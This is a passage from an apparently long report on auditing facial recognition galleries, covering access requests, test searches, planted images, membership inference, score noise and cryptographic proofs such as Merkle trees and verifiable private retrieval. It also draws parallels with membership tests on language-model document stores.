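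The sample must also come from the whole gallery. If an operator hands over a spreadsheet of 16 million image numbers, any entry it left out cannot appear in the sample. As with the operator's other records, the auditor should check the spreadsheet against the live system's template count, and choose the random numbers only after the operator has fixed the list. Neither step helps if the software reports a false count.

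### Asking an operator about one face

People can sometimes use access requests to check gallery entries that no inspector has examined. European and British data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, and California gave its residents a similar right in 2020. In January of that year, a New York Times article made Clearview widely known, and journalists and campaigners began sending the company requests.

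Clearview asked people for a photograph of themselves and proof of identity, and then searched its gallery for the face. Thomas Smith, a writer in California, received a file that included articles about him from an alumni magazine, the page of a programmers' group he had forgotten joining, posts from a blog he ran with his wife, and the address of his Facebook page. Anna Merlan, a reporter at Vice, got pictures dating from 2004 to 2019, some from the social network Myspace.

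These replies are some of the best public evidence of where scraped images came from, because they show individual entries with their sources. The recipients could also confirm whether each picture showed them, which Clearview's staff could not do. But the recipients did not choose which entries Clearview showed them, and they could not tell whether the file was complete.

Matthias Marx, a German computer security researcher, sent Clearview an access request with a photograph of himself in early 2020 and learned that the company had matched his face. He complained to the data protection authority in Hamburg, which decided in January 2021 that Clearview should delete the template it had computed from his face. The order applied only to Marx and did not cover Clearview's photographs of him.

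Getting answers from Clearview soon became harder. The French data protection authority, CNIL, found that it limited access to data collected in the previous 12 months, allowed only two requests a year, and answered some people only after they wrote many times. The 12-month limit would have removed most of the pictures from Merlan's file. In Britain, the ICO objected that by asking people for extra information, including photographs, Clearview could discourage them from making a request. The Greek authority acted on a complaint from a woman whose request Clearview had not satisfied, and the Dutch authority found that the company did not cooperate with access requests at all. Clearview maintains that European data protection law does not apply to it.

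It has a reasonable defence for asking applicants for photographs. Its gallery is organised by face, not name, so it can't find somebody without a picture. It also has to check that the person asking is the person in the picture, or a stalker could use an access request to obtain a victim's file. Facewatch, which asked Warren Rajah for his passport, has the same problem. An operator could reduce the loss of privacy by deleting the new photograph as soon as it had searched for the face, but the applicant would have to trust it to do so.

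A positive reply to an access request is strong evidence, because an operator has little reason to invent an entry and the applicant can recognise the picture. A negative reply is weak evidence, because the operator may not have looked, or may have searched only one of its galleries. Even if the search is honest, software that misses 3% of enrolled people at the operator's threshold will cause about one in 33 enrolled applicants to be told that the operator has no entry for them.

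Enough access requests could show how many people Clearview's gallery contains, which nobody outside the company can now determine. If a regulator chose 1,000 British adults at random, all of them sent requests, and Clearview reported matches for 620, the share of British adults in the gallery would be between about 59% and 65%, or some 32 to 36 million people. Volunteers would skew the estimate, because people who sign up for a privacy campaign probably have fewer pictures online than other people, and journalists probably have more. A regulator with powers over Clearview would have to be involved to make the company answer.

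### How far this evidence answers the three audit questions

Inspections have only partly shown whether face galleries are lawful. They have found that British police hold custody images they should have deleted, although nobody has reliably counted them. Access requests have shown where Clearview found a few people's pictures. Inspectors have hardly tested whether images carry the right name. Evidence about that comes mainly from the people in the pictures, who usually cannot check unless something has already gone wrong.

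The inspections have revealed almost nothing about who is in the gallery and in what proportions, although an auditor with access could establish this more easily than lawfulness. If the gallery records sex, age and ethnicity, one database query would give the counts. Otherwise, the auditor could look up those details in the custody records for 1,000 random entries. A group that made up 10% of the sample would make up between about 8% and 12% of the gallery, which is precise enough for the formulas that predict false matches. The ICO's advice to include the watchlist in bias tests is a step towards this, but forces would be measuring their own lists.

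No inspection has shown that the list it examined was the one the live system searched, or that it was the only list. In Britain, the best chance to change this may be the independent watchdog for police technology that the government promised on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). To check a gallery, the watchdog's staff would need the right to read policies, draw entries from the live system and compare those entries with court records.

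Inspections can cover only the galleries the watchdog knows about, and sometimes the operator doesn't know about them either. In 2021 the US Government Accountability Office asked 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers about the face recognition systems they used, and found that 13 did not track which outside systems their staff searched. One agency told the auditors that its employees used none, then polled them and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on an outside system.

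## Inferring a gallery's contents from a system's answers

An outsider who cannot inspect a gallery may still be able to search it. The results depend on who is enrolled, so they reveal something about the gallery even when the operator publishes nothing. A returned picture with a link is far more useful to an auditor than a name, and a name is more useful than an alarm.

### Searching for oneself

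The simplest test is to submit a new photograph of one's own face and see what the system returns. Anyone can do this with PimEyes, but to test Clearview, a member of the public has to make an access request and trust the company to run the search properly.

If the service returns a picture that the person recognises as their own, the match is not a lookalike, and the link shows where the picture was online. But the match proves only that the system can reach the picture, not that the picture is in the service's own gallery. *E-MIA* (2026), which covers similar tests on language models, distinguishes between a document being in a system's store and the system being able to retrieve it. A face search service that passed probes on to a partner's gallery would return the partner's pictures, and the person searching would see no difference.

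A miss is harder to interpret. The person may not be enrolled, or their picture may have scored below the threshold. The operator may also be hiding them, as PimEyes does with people who opt out and as Clearview agreed to do with Illinois residents.

People can also hide themselves from a face search. *FoggySight* (2020) tested small changes to photographs that make a search service rank them badly. Altering every photograph of a person in the searched collection, by an amount equal to 4% of the normal variation in pixel values, kept almost all of them out of the top results. The person appeared in the top 100 in only about 10% of searches, although every picture was still in the collection. Leaving a quarter of the photographs unaltered made the person much easier to find.

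To judge how strongly a failed search suggests that someone is not in the gallery, an auditor needs to know how often the system misses people who are. The auditor can estimate this by searching for people known to be enrolled. Suppose 100 volunteers have confirmed through access requests that they are in the gallery, and searches with their own photos find 90 of them. The miss rate is then about 10%. For someone with a 50% chance of being enrolled before the search, a miss lowers that chance to about 9%.

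### Planting a marked image

A self-search rarely shows when the operator acquired a picture, and the source may be unclear because the same photograph may be on several sites. An auditor can avoid both problems by planting a picture. The auditor chooses a face that appears nowhere else online, checks that a search for it returns nothing, and publishes a photograph of it on a page with its own address. The auditor then repeats the search every week with a different photograph of the same face. If the planted picture turns up, somebody's crawler copied that page, and the dates of the last miss and the first hit show roughly when the picture reached the gallery. The auditor can then take the page down and keep searching to see whether the gallery keeps faces after their source has gone.

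The mark can be as simple as a different background object for each site if the service returns the picture itself. If it returns only a name or a score, a background mark is useless because the system compares templates computed from the face, so the face itself has to be the mark. A synthetic face under an invented name would work, since neither should exist anywhere else.

If the auditor plants faces on 30 sites and searches return none of them, the crawler probably reaches fewer than 9.5% of similar sites, according to the sampling formula used for inspections. This limit assumes that the search would have found any planted face in the gallery and that the crawler had enough time to reach the sites. It does not apply to other kinds of site.

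Planting photographs works only for galleries that collect images from the web, since outsiders cannot plant a booking photograph. Volunteers' faces may also stay in a commercial gallery permanently, which is a reason to prefer synthetic faces.

### Tests of whether the person is enrolled

Many systems return someone for every search, often a stranger whose picture the searcher can't check. So the auditor needs a rule for deciding whether the top result is the person searched for or just the closest face in a gallery that doesn't include that person.

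The usual rule is a score threshold. Pangelinan and colleagues compared it with their own test, which checks whether ten copies of a matching model agree on who ranks first. They tried a fixed threshold, chosen once on good photographs, as an operator could do. They also tried one that they re-tuned for every gallery and every level of image quality using the right answers, which no operator would have. The table gives the share of people each rule classified correctly in a gallery of 12,926 people with one picture each. The degraded probes measured 14 by 14 pixels, with about five pixels between the eyes.

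| Rule | Clear probe, enrolled | Clear probe, not enrolled | 14×14 probe, enrolled | 14×14 probe, not enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 98.9% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Re-tuned threshold | 99.6% | 99.5% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Ten models agree | 99.9% | 94.3% | 27.7% | 98.1% |

With clear probes, an ordinary threshold works better than agreement among the ten models. But the best threshold drops from about 0.5 for clear probes to about 0.3 for the worst ones, and nobody can reset it for each probe. Agreement among the models needs no such setting. With bad probes, it misses most enrolled people but seldom accepts someone who isn't in the gallery.

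The test also did better with more models. With two, it correctly recognised only 64.8% of unenrolled people in clear probes as unenrolled, because two models often agree on the same lookalike. With four, it recognised 85.5%. The paper leaves open whether ten more varied models would do better than ten copies of one, and what happens in a gallery of millions, where one lookalike might be close enough to the probe to come first for all ten.

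Bhatta and colleagues use the ranks of the top-ranked person's other photographs, a signal that could have warned the analyst in the Robert Williams case. If the top result is someone other than the person being searched for, the match may rest on a similar expression, beard or lighting, and that person's other photographs should rank much lower.

The researchers tested this on the MORPH booking photographs. Each person had four pictures in the gallery, and the probe was their newest one. The researchers searched for everyone twice, once with the person's pictures in the gallery and once without, then trained a small neural network to tell the two cases apart using the ranks of the top-ranked person's other three pictures. For Black men, using the AdaFace model, the network was right in 97.7% of searches with clear probes, 97.4% with blurred probes and 93.3% with probes shrunk to 28 by 28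 pixels. With FaceNet, an older model, accuracy on the shrunken probes fell to between 50% and 54%, little better than chance.

A score threshold was right only about 71% of the time in the same comparison, but the researchers had set it strictly, to allow one false positive in 10,000 searches. Pangelinan and colleagues chose a threshold that balanced false positives against false negatives and got more than 99% with clear probes, so the size of the rank test's improvement depends heavily on the choice of threshold. With shrunken probes, a method that fuses several enrolled pictures into one score slightly beat the rank test, at 93.5%. The rank test also needs several photographs of each person on file, and Bhatta and colleagues trained a separate network for each demographic group and image condition.

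An outsider can seldom use either of the newer tests. The rank test requires the position of every gallery picture of the top-ranked person, and some may be thousands of places down the list. The ten-model test requires the gallery's photographs, so that each model can compute its own templates. An inspector could demand these, and a defendant's expert might too. A member of the public could only try something cruder, such as submitting ten photographs of the same face to one system and checking whether the same person always comes first, which neither study tried.

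### What one positive result is worth

Even an accurate test gives mostly wrong positives when few of the people tested are enrolled. Suppose an auditor runs the ten-model test on clear photographs of 10,000 people, 1% of whom are in the gallery. The test correctly flags virtually all of the 100 enrolled people, but it also wrongly flags 5.7% of the other 9,900, or about 564 people. Only about 15% of the 664 positives are therefore correct.

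In general, if π is the share of people tested who are enrolled, t the share of enrolled people the test recognises and f the share of unenrolled people it wrongly accepts, the chance that a positive is right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this to the figures above.

| Share of those tested who are enrolled | Ten models, clear probes | Ten models, 14×14 probes | Fixed threshold, clear probes |
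|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13% | 83% |
| 10% | 66% | 62% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 94% | almost 100% |

The last column looks reassuring only because the gallery is small. If searches for people who aren't in the gallery return false positives 0.2% of the time with 12,926 people enrolled, the formula for gallery size gives a rate of about 14% with a million. If 1% of the people tested are enrolled, only about 7% of positives would then be correct.

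A negative result is almost conclusive with clear probes, because the ten-model test misses only one enrolled person in a thousand. With the 14-pixel probes, the test misses 72 of the 100 enrolled people, so a negative lowers the chance that someone is enrolled only from 1% to 0.7%.

Repeating a test on the same person is of limited help, because someone with a close lookalike in the gallery will keep matching that lookalike. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) describes a similar problem in tests on machine learning models, where non-members that resemble a member get similar scores. It also points out that true members are a tiny fraction of everything one could test.

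### Testing a source instead of a person

An auditor who wants to know where a gallery came from doesn't need to be right about any particular person. Suppose the auditor suspects that an operator scraped a particular dating site. The auditor recruits 200 people with photographs on the site and 200 similar people without, then runs the ten-model test on clear pictures of all of them.

If a tenth of the site's people are enrolled and none of the controls are, about 30 of the 200 site members will test positive, 20 of them correctly and 10 by mistake, as will about 11 of the controls, all by mistake. If the two groups were equally likely to test positive, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries. The result is therefore strong evidence that some of the site's people are enrolled, although each positive among them has a one in three chance of being wrong. The auditor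 can also estimate the share of the site's people who are enrolled, which here is about 10%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 16%.

The test depends on choosing the controls well. People on a dating site may be younger than the controls or have more pictures elsewhere, and their faces in the gallery may have come from those other pages. Recruiting only people with no other photographs online would deal with this, though they may be hard to find. Controls can also be in the gallery from another source. If 5% of them are, about 21 will test positive, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 30 and 21 roughly one time in ten. With 1,000 people in each group, the evidence would be strong again.

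This is dataset inference applied to a gallery. It tests a whole collection at once, so weak evidence about each member adds up. Planting images is a better test of whether a crawler visits a site now, but comparing groups can also reveal what it copied years ago.

### Tests of what a model was trained on

Researchers have published many membership inference tests for face recognition, but most check whether a developer trained the matching model on a person's pictures, not whether the gallery contains them. This difference is easy to miss when a company such as Clearview could use the same scraped faces for both training and its gallery.

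The developer trains the network until different pictures of each person in the training set produce similar templates. These tests work because the network does this a little better for those people than for others, so their templates cluster more tightly.

*FACE-AUDITOR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on this effect. The auditor first trains a stand-in model on a known set of other faces to learn how similarity scores differ between people inside and outside the training set. The auditor then queries the suspect system with several pictures of the person, which need not be the ones the developer used, and classifies the resulting scores. Comparing the photographs directly as well makes the test more accurate, because it shows how similar the scores ought to be. Accuracy reached 99% in the best case.

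That case involved the simplest of the three kinds of model tested, and Chen and colleagues found that better models were harder to audit. The tested models recognised faces with 46% to 94% accuracy, well below that of the products police buy.

Like the other tests, *FACE-AUDITOR* examines a system's training set and can't reveal whom the operator has enrolled in the gallery. It targets "few-shot" systems, which compare a probe with a handful of reference pictures of each authorised person, called the support set. In a working system, the support set is the gallery, but in the test the auditor supplies it. Chen and colleagues also warn that being recognised doesn't show that someone was in the training data, since a good model gives accurate scores for faces it has never processed. In *Anonymity Unveiled*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2025) offer ordinary users a tool for checking whether a developer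 trained a model on their data, such as pictures of their faces, but it doesn't cover galleries either.

The trace in the model also fades as training sets grow. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, trained 180 face recognition models, varying the network size, the training method, the length of training and the number of people in the training set. For each person they measured how tightly the templates clustered, in four different ways. They report the results as an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person from the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen person from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. These are the results after the longest training, for people drawn from the same web collection:

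| People in the training set | AUC, best single measure | AUC, all four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

The number of people and the length of training explained nearly all of the variation, while the network and training method hardly mattered. Large public training collections now contain about two million people, so the signal in a modern commercial model is probably even fainter. An auditor would also need templates in a readable format to measure it.

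Even a weak membership signal could support a test of a whole collection. If scores follow a bell curve, an AUC of 0.7 means that members score about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher than non-members on average. With 200 members and 200 non-members, that gap would be more than seven times its standard error.

Differences between photographs can produce the same gap. Öztürk and Marcel compared two sets of pictures of the same 500 people, none of whom were in the training data. One set was all frontal and the other included profiles. Switching non-members from the frontal set to the mixed set would raise an AUC of 0.71 by 0.26, more than training had contributed above chance. Poor image quality had nearly as large an effect. An auditor who compared sharp portraits from a suspected source with blurry controls would therefore conclude that the source was in the training set whether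 or not it was, and testing more people would make a wrong conclusion look more certain.

### Tests on the document stores that language models search

The closest parallel to a gallery is the store of documents that many language models search before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An insurer, for example, may connect a model to its internal files. For each question, the system retrieves a few relevant documents, and the model writes its reply from them. As with a gallery, staff can add or remove documents at any time without retraining the model, and outsiders see only the replies.

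*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the usual test for whether a system's store contains a document. An outsider turns the document into a query and infers that it is in the store if the reply matches it closely enough. Early versions asked the model whether a passage appeared in its context, or told it to repeat everything there. Operators can spot and block such requests.

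*Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary questions instead. The tester has a copy of the document and writes five broad questions that the document answers. Software then splits each reply into separate claims and checks which ones follow from the document. If the store holds the document, the replies should contain many of its particular facts. Otherwise, the model will often decline to answer or write something the document doesn't support. On collections of nutrition, science and COVID-19 documents, the method reached an AUC of up to 0.991. The best earlier method using natural questions reached 0.915 with 30 questions.

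It is easier to test whether a system holds a particular document than a particular face, because a reply can repeat several facts from the document. A face search that returns only a score gives the tester one number. Either test can mislead, because the output may come from a different entry, such as another document that reports the same facts or a photo of someone who looks similar.

*Ward* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) shows that inferring a store's contents from a system's answers can lead to false accusations, and that planting marks in the documents avoids them. The tests used articles about fictional events, so that no model could have learned the facts in training, and the harder version put four articles about each event in the store. One simple method asks questions that only the owner's documents should answer. It made no errors when each fact appeared only once. When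 facts were duplicated and the model was told not to reveal its sources, the method wrongly accused the operator of using the owner's documents every time they were absent.

Their own method marks the documents before the owner publishes them. A language model rewrites each one while slightly favouring certain words. At each step a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, with a quarter of them green, and the rewriting model leans towards green. Readers notice nothing. If another model later draws on these documents, some of the preference carries over into its replies. The owner asks a question about each document, counts the green words in all the replies and calculates

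z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T),

where G is the number of green words, T the total number of words and γ the green share expected by chance, here 0.25. (Strictly, the method counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose 100 replies contain 40,000 words, of which 10,400 are green instead of the expected 10,000. Then z = 400/86.6 = 4.6, and chance would produce a result that high about twice in a million tries. A rise from 25% to 26% is enough, although no single reply would look suspicious.

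In the harder version, with 200 marked documents and a store of 3,000, the method was right in every run for three language models, including when the marked documents were absent. Eighty documents were enough for perfect accuracy.

A planted face is the equivalent of a marked document. An odd object in the background or an invented name distinguishes it from a lookalike. When a face system returns only scores, any one score proves little, but the statistical method suggests that an auditor who had planted 200 faces could compare their scores with those of 200 similar faces that were never published. With marked documents, unlike faces, an auditor can use the secret key to calculate the chance of a false accusation in advance.

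### Cross-searching two collections

An auditor who holds two collections of photographs can search one against the other. For example, a regulator with a copy of a police gallery could search it for the faces of 10,000 people whose cases ended without a conviction. The search could find different photographs of the same people, as well as pictures filed under the wrong record, which the lookup by case number described in the previous section would miss.

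The threshold is again hard to set, because the best match among millions of strangers can score highly. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) describe a good way to set it in *Contamination at the Operating Point*. They wanted to know how many people in face recognition test sets also appear in WebFace42M, a training collection of about two million people. They took 4,000 people from WebFace42M and searched for each after removing that person's own entry, which showed how high the best match can score when the right person is known to be missing. They then set the threshold so that only 0.1% of those searches exceeded it.

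The audit also used a matching model trained on a collection other than WebFace42M. A model trained on WebFace42M would have given unusually high scores to the people in it, which would have biased the audit towards finding them. For the same reason, a gallery auditor should not use a model trained on the operator's own pictures.

The searches flagged 88.6% of the people in MS1MV3, another training collection, and 14.3% of those in IJB-C, a widely used test set of 3,531 people. The creators of WebFace42M had already tried to remove everyone in IJB-C, using a fixed similarity score of 0.7 as the cutoff. Even so, 148 of the flagged people scored above that cutoff.

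People who checked 100 of the IJB-C flags by eye confirmed 69.2% of them, presumably leaving aside a few they couldn't judge. At the calibrated false positive rate of 0.1%, about four of the 3,531 people should have been flagged by mistake, but the check implies that about 157 of the 510 flags were wrong or unconfirmed. One likely reason is that the calibration used one good template per person, while the real searches took the best score from several pictures, some of them poor. An auditor should calibrate with the same kind and number of photographs as in the real search, and still check a sample of matches by hand.

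One way to look for wrong identities without outside records is to search a gallery against itself, which would find faces filed under two names. At the speed of the fast-search product mentioned in the first section, 16 million searches would take a single processor core only a few hours. Checking the results would take much longer. Dai and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, chains of similar strangers link into one enormous group. Someone would also have to sort out identical twins by hand.

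### Noisy scores and other defences

An operator may have good reasons to block tests like these, though doing so also blocks auditors. A wanted man could use them to find out whether he was on a police watchlist, and a stalker could use them to check whether a victim's new photographs were online.

The obvious measure is to stop returning scores, or to add random noise to them. *ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) adds noise to meet a formal standard called differential privacy. Roughly, replacing one person in the gallery with another must not change the chance of any result by more than a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. The software then clips the noisy scores to the possible range of −1 to 1. The paper tests this on seven face recognition benchmarks and shows how to adjust the threshold afterwards to restore a chosen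 error rate, provided the noisy scores still allow it.

Strong differential privacy would make an identification system useless, because the system has to answer differently when a person is in the gallery, and an outsider can measure that difference. Suppose a search returns somebody in 1% of cases when the person isn't enrolled. An ε of 1 lets that rate rise by a factor of at most e, to about 2.7%, when the person is enrolled. Finding 95% of enrolled people at the same false positive rate needs an ε of at least about 4.6, and at that level a search for one's own face could show almost conclusively whether one is enrolled.

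The noise itself would also have to be huge. By the paper's formula, its standard deviation is

σ = Δ√(2 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

where Δ is the most that changing one record can alter the released scores. For cosine scores that is 2. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 9.9, on a scale that runs only from −1 to 1. An operator could add much less noise and give up the formal guarantee, but then a patient tester could average it away. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 falls to 0.02 over 25 repeated searches, unless the system returns the same noisy score each time. Razeghi and Rahimi analyse a single release of scores, and each further release costs more privacy.

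Operators can also try to detect people who are testing their systems. On document stores, this works poorly when the test questions are worded naturally. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-4, used as a filter, caught only about 6% of their test questions, while a detector for questions unusually close to one document wrongly flagged up to 88% of ordinary ones. A test search for a face is even harder to tell from ordinary use, since every customer submits a face. But the operator can see which account is searching, and can easily recognise a regulator's test account or a well-known campaigner's face. If it removed the results of those searches, the tester would see the same empty page as if the person had never been enrolled.

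## Cryptographic proof of what a system searches

An operator that can recognise an auditor's searches can also choose what they return. Cryptographers have worked on this problem mostly for lists of dangerous links and illegal images. They have the operator publicly commit to the list's contents before anyone searches it, then attach a proof to each answer that the auditor can check.

### Committing to a list

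The hash in the police exchange format reveals any change to one image file. A Merkle tree produces a single hash that does the same for a whole list.

Suppose a gallery has four entries, with record numbers 104, 250, 377 and 912. Each entry holds a template and the details on file, such as the source and the date of capture. The operator hashes each entry to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, hashes these in pairs, and then hashes the two results together:

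a = H(h₁, h₂), b = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(a, b).

The operator publishes the root, which is 32 bytes long however long the list is. If someone later alters entry 250, then h₂, a and the root all change. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different list with the same root, so publishing the root commits the operator to these four entries.

To prove that entry 250 is in the gallery, the operator gives the auditor the entry, h₁ and b. The auditor hashes the entry to get h₂, combines it with h₁ to get a, combines a with b, and compares the result with the published root. The auditor never receives the other three entries. Each doubling of the list adds one hash to the proof, so a gallery of 16 million entries needs 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

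Hashing alone doesn't always hide an entry. If an entry held only a name and a date of birth, someone with its hash could hash likely combinations until one matched. *Trust but Verify* (2021), a design for mobility data, adds a random number to each item before hashing it, so a proof for one item reveals nothing about the others.

### Proving that an entry is absent

If the list is in order, the operator can prove that the gallery has no record 300 by showing that records 250 and 377 are the second and third entries. That proof would disclose two other people's records, so *An Efficient Dynamic and Distributed RSA Accumulator* (2009) describes a version that sorts the hashes of the entries and commits to each neighbouring pair. The proof then reveals only two hashes.

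Both versions rely on the operator to sort the list correctly. If the operator put record 300 after 912, it could prove to one person that 300 was present and to another that it was absent. An auditor with the full list could detect this by rebuilding the tree. Bauer (2018), in *Proofs of Zero Knowledge*, prevents it by using the hash of each record number to set the entry's position in an enormous, almost entirely empty tree. Each number has only one possible position, so the operator proves absence by showing that the position is empty. With the 160-bit hash in Bauer's example, each answer takes at most 6,400 bytes.

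### One list for everyone

An operator could still give the auditor one root and everybody else another. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) addresses this in a Google design for phones that check links or files against a list of harmful ones. The operator adds a hash of each new version of the list to a log that can only grow, then signs the log's latest root together with the time. It posts that root on a public bulletin board, or has outside witnesses confirm that each root extends the earlier ones. Whoever supplies an entry to the list also signs it, and the phone ignores any match that lacks enough signatures.

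An auditor with special access can rebuild the list as it stood at any time. A user who objects to a match can take the evidence to a judge or a journalist, who can check the signatures without access to the list. Thomas and colleagues compared eight earlier designs and found that none proved where entries came from, that everyone was getting the same list, or that an auditor could reconstruct it.

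The design makes cheating easier to detect, but it doesn't stop a supplier from adding a bad entry. It assumes that suppliers may cheat but don't want to get caught.

### Proofs for lists of illegal images

In August 2021 Apple announced a system to check photographs that people uploaded to iCloud against a list of known child abuse images. Users could not inspect the list, so they had to trust that it held nothing else, much as people photographed by the police have to trust a force's account of its gallery. Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, designed three additions to systems of this kind:

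- Outside groups certify that they approve the list.
- The operator proves that a particular lawful image is not on the list, without revealing what is.
- Users whose images match by mistake eventually receive notice.

For a face gallery, a regulator could certify the list of photographs, and a person could ask for proof that a particular photograph was not in it. Notifying people would help the many who never learn that police searched for their face, but it would be harder to arrange than in a system that looks for copies of an image. There, a reviewer can recognise a false match by looking at the two images, while a false match between two faces may only come out if detectives investigate, and often they don't.

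Scheffler and colleagues call their protocols practical and efficient. In *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*, Bartusek, Garg and colleagues measured the overhead of a related scheme. It lets a messaging service identify who first sent a listed image, but nobody else. Any user can check, without seeing the list, that a body such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children authorised it. Signing or verifying a message took tens of milliseconds, and the scheme added about 3.5 kilobytes to each message, under 1% of the size of a typical image.

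The scheme fails if the operator and the authorising body are both corrupt when the operator creates its keys. With several authorising bodies, all of them would have to be corrupt. Apple's protocol limited only the number of entries. Bartusek and colleagues found that its security proof held only if that limit was large, so a dishonest operator could load far more entries than an honest one would.

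Users have to trust the software as well as the list of images. Scheffler and colleagues treat these as separate problems and say that technology alone cannot fully solve either. According to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024), researchers have shown that someone could hide a face recognition function inside such scanning software, and a proof about the list would not expose it.

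Apple abandoned its plan after a backlash from privacy groups, and said in August 2023 that it could not build the system without endangering its users' security and privacy. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, wrote the code for the three proofs, *public-verification* (2021), for Apple's design and last changed it in December 2022.

### Checking each answer against the list

An auditor who requests a specific gallery entry shows the operator which entry to clean up. Private information retrieval lets a client fetch an entry from a database without the server learning which one. Most such schemes assume the server answers correctly. De Castro and Lee (2024) point out in *VeriSimplePIR* that a dishonest server could change the whole database for one client, or corrupt a few entries and learn from the client's reaction which entry it had requested.

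Their scheme ties every answer to one database, fixed before the first request. Treat the database as a grid of numbers, D. In a preparatory step, the client chooses a secret grid C of random zeros and ones, sends it in encrypted form, and obtains Z = CD. It later sends an encrypted request u, and the server returns v = Du. The client checks that

Cv = Zu.

If the answer is right, both sides equal CDu. If it is wrong, each row of C has at least a 50% chance of exposing it, so with 40 rows the chance of missing a wrong answer is less than one in a trillion. The client can keep reusing Z for new requests until an answer fails the check.

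This verification increased communication by 13% to 50% and the server's computation by up to 40%, compared with SimplePIR, the fast unverified scheme it extends. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?*, have since removed both increases from the request stage, although the preparation remains. The table gives their scheme's time per request and the number of templates each database could hold if a template were 512 one-byte numbers.

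| Database | Time per request | Templates it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 512 MB | 69 ms | 1 million |
| 1 GB | 115 ms | 2 million |
| 4 GB | 358 ms | 8 million |
| 8 GB | 657 ms | 16 million |
| 16 GB | 1,244 ms | 32 million |

After the preparation, an auditor could draw 1,000 random entries from a gallery of 16 million in about 11 minutes. The operator would learn which entries had been drawn only when the auditor asked for the case files, too late to alter the entries. But the auditor would be fetching entries by number, and they might come from a different server than the one police use to search for faces.

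### From exact copies to similar faces

Two photographs of the same man have different hashes and templates, so Clearview could prove that one photograph was not in its gallery even if the gallery contained ten others of him.

A proof about a face search would have to cover the scores. *Verifying Search Results Over Web Collections* (Goodrich, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes between a correct result, which satisfies the query, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Correctness is easy to check for a face search. The operator proves that the returned entry is in the tree, and the auditor recomputes its score against the probe.

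Completeness is much harder to prove. The proof that used neighbouring entries works because the list has one fixed order, but each probe ranks the gallery differently. To prove that nobody else scored higher, the operator has to account for every comparison. With 16 million templates of 512 numbers, that takes about 8.2 billion multiplications per search. Cryptographers know how to prove that such a computation is correct without revealing the data, but generating the proof takes far more work than the search.

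Thomas and colleagues avoided approximate matching because they judged that it could not run in near real time without leaking something about the user's file, and that attackers could craft images to trigger false matches.

Rerunning a sample of searches would take less computation. For each search, the operator would log the probe, the software version and the gallery's root. The root would identify the gallery's exact contents, whereas the AI Act's log identifies the gallery only by naming the database. An inspector could later restore the gallery, check it against the root and repeat the search. If 300 random searches all gave the logged results, probably fewer than 1% of logged searches were altered. The operator would have to keep enough history to restore any past version of the gallery, and the inspector would need access to the faces.

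### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area designed to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing it. The chip hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor can check the signature to learn which program is running, a process called attestation. If the program also computes the Merkle root of the gallery it loads and includes that root in the signed statement, the auditor learns which gallery it searches, while the templates stay inside the sealed area.

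This suits face galleries because the program can be the vendor's ordinary matching software, so approximate matching needs no special mathematics. Someone still has to review the code, because a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what it does.

The auditor also has to trust the chip. Thomas and colleagues rejected secure hardware for their design because of attacks on SGX, Intel's version of it. The risk is greater when the operator is the one being audited, because it has the machine in its own building and the strongest motive to break into it.

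### Additions, deletions and sensitive entries

Updating a Merkle tree each day takes little computation. If staff add 2,000 people and delete 1,500 from a gallery of 16 million, the operator recomputes about 24 hashes for each change, or 84,000 in total, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second. Committing to neighbouring pairs triples the work, because each addition or deletion changes three pairs. The other methods are harder to update. Verifiable retrieval would need new preparation when the database changed. Bartusek and colleagues' method fixes the list when the operator creates its keys, and they leave updates to future work.

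A log that lets an auditor rebuild every past version of a gallery would keep faces that the operator is legally required to delete. The operator could instead erase the entry and its random number and keep only the hash, from which nobody could recover the face. Anyone with a copy of their own entry, its random number and the accompanying hashes could still prove that they had been enrolled.

London's Metropolitan Police could use a Merkle tree for its live watchlists, which it deletes within 24 hours. If it published the tree's root before each deployment, officers could give anyone they stopped a copy of that person's entry and the proof that it was on the list. For a list of 10,000 people, the proof would need 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The police could leave out of the entry any details of an investigation that they might object to handing over.

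A wanted person could learn as much from an absence proof as from a test search, so an operator could restrict these proofs to regulators, or to people who have made an access request and proved their identity. A proof that an entry is no longer on the list does not show that staff erased every copy of the picture.

### A second gallery

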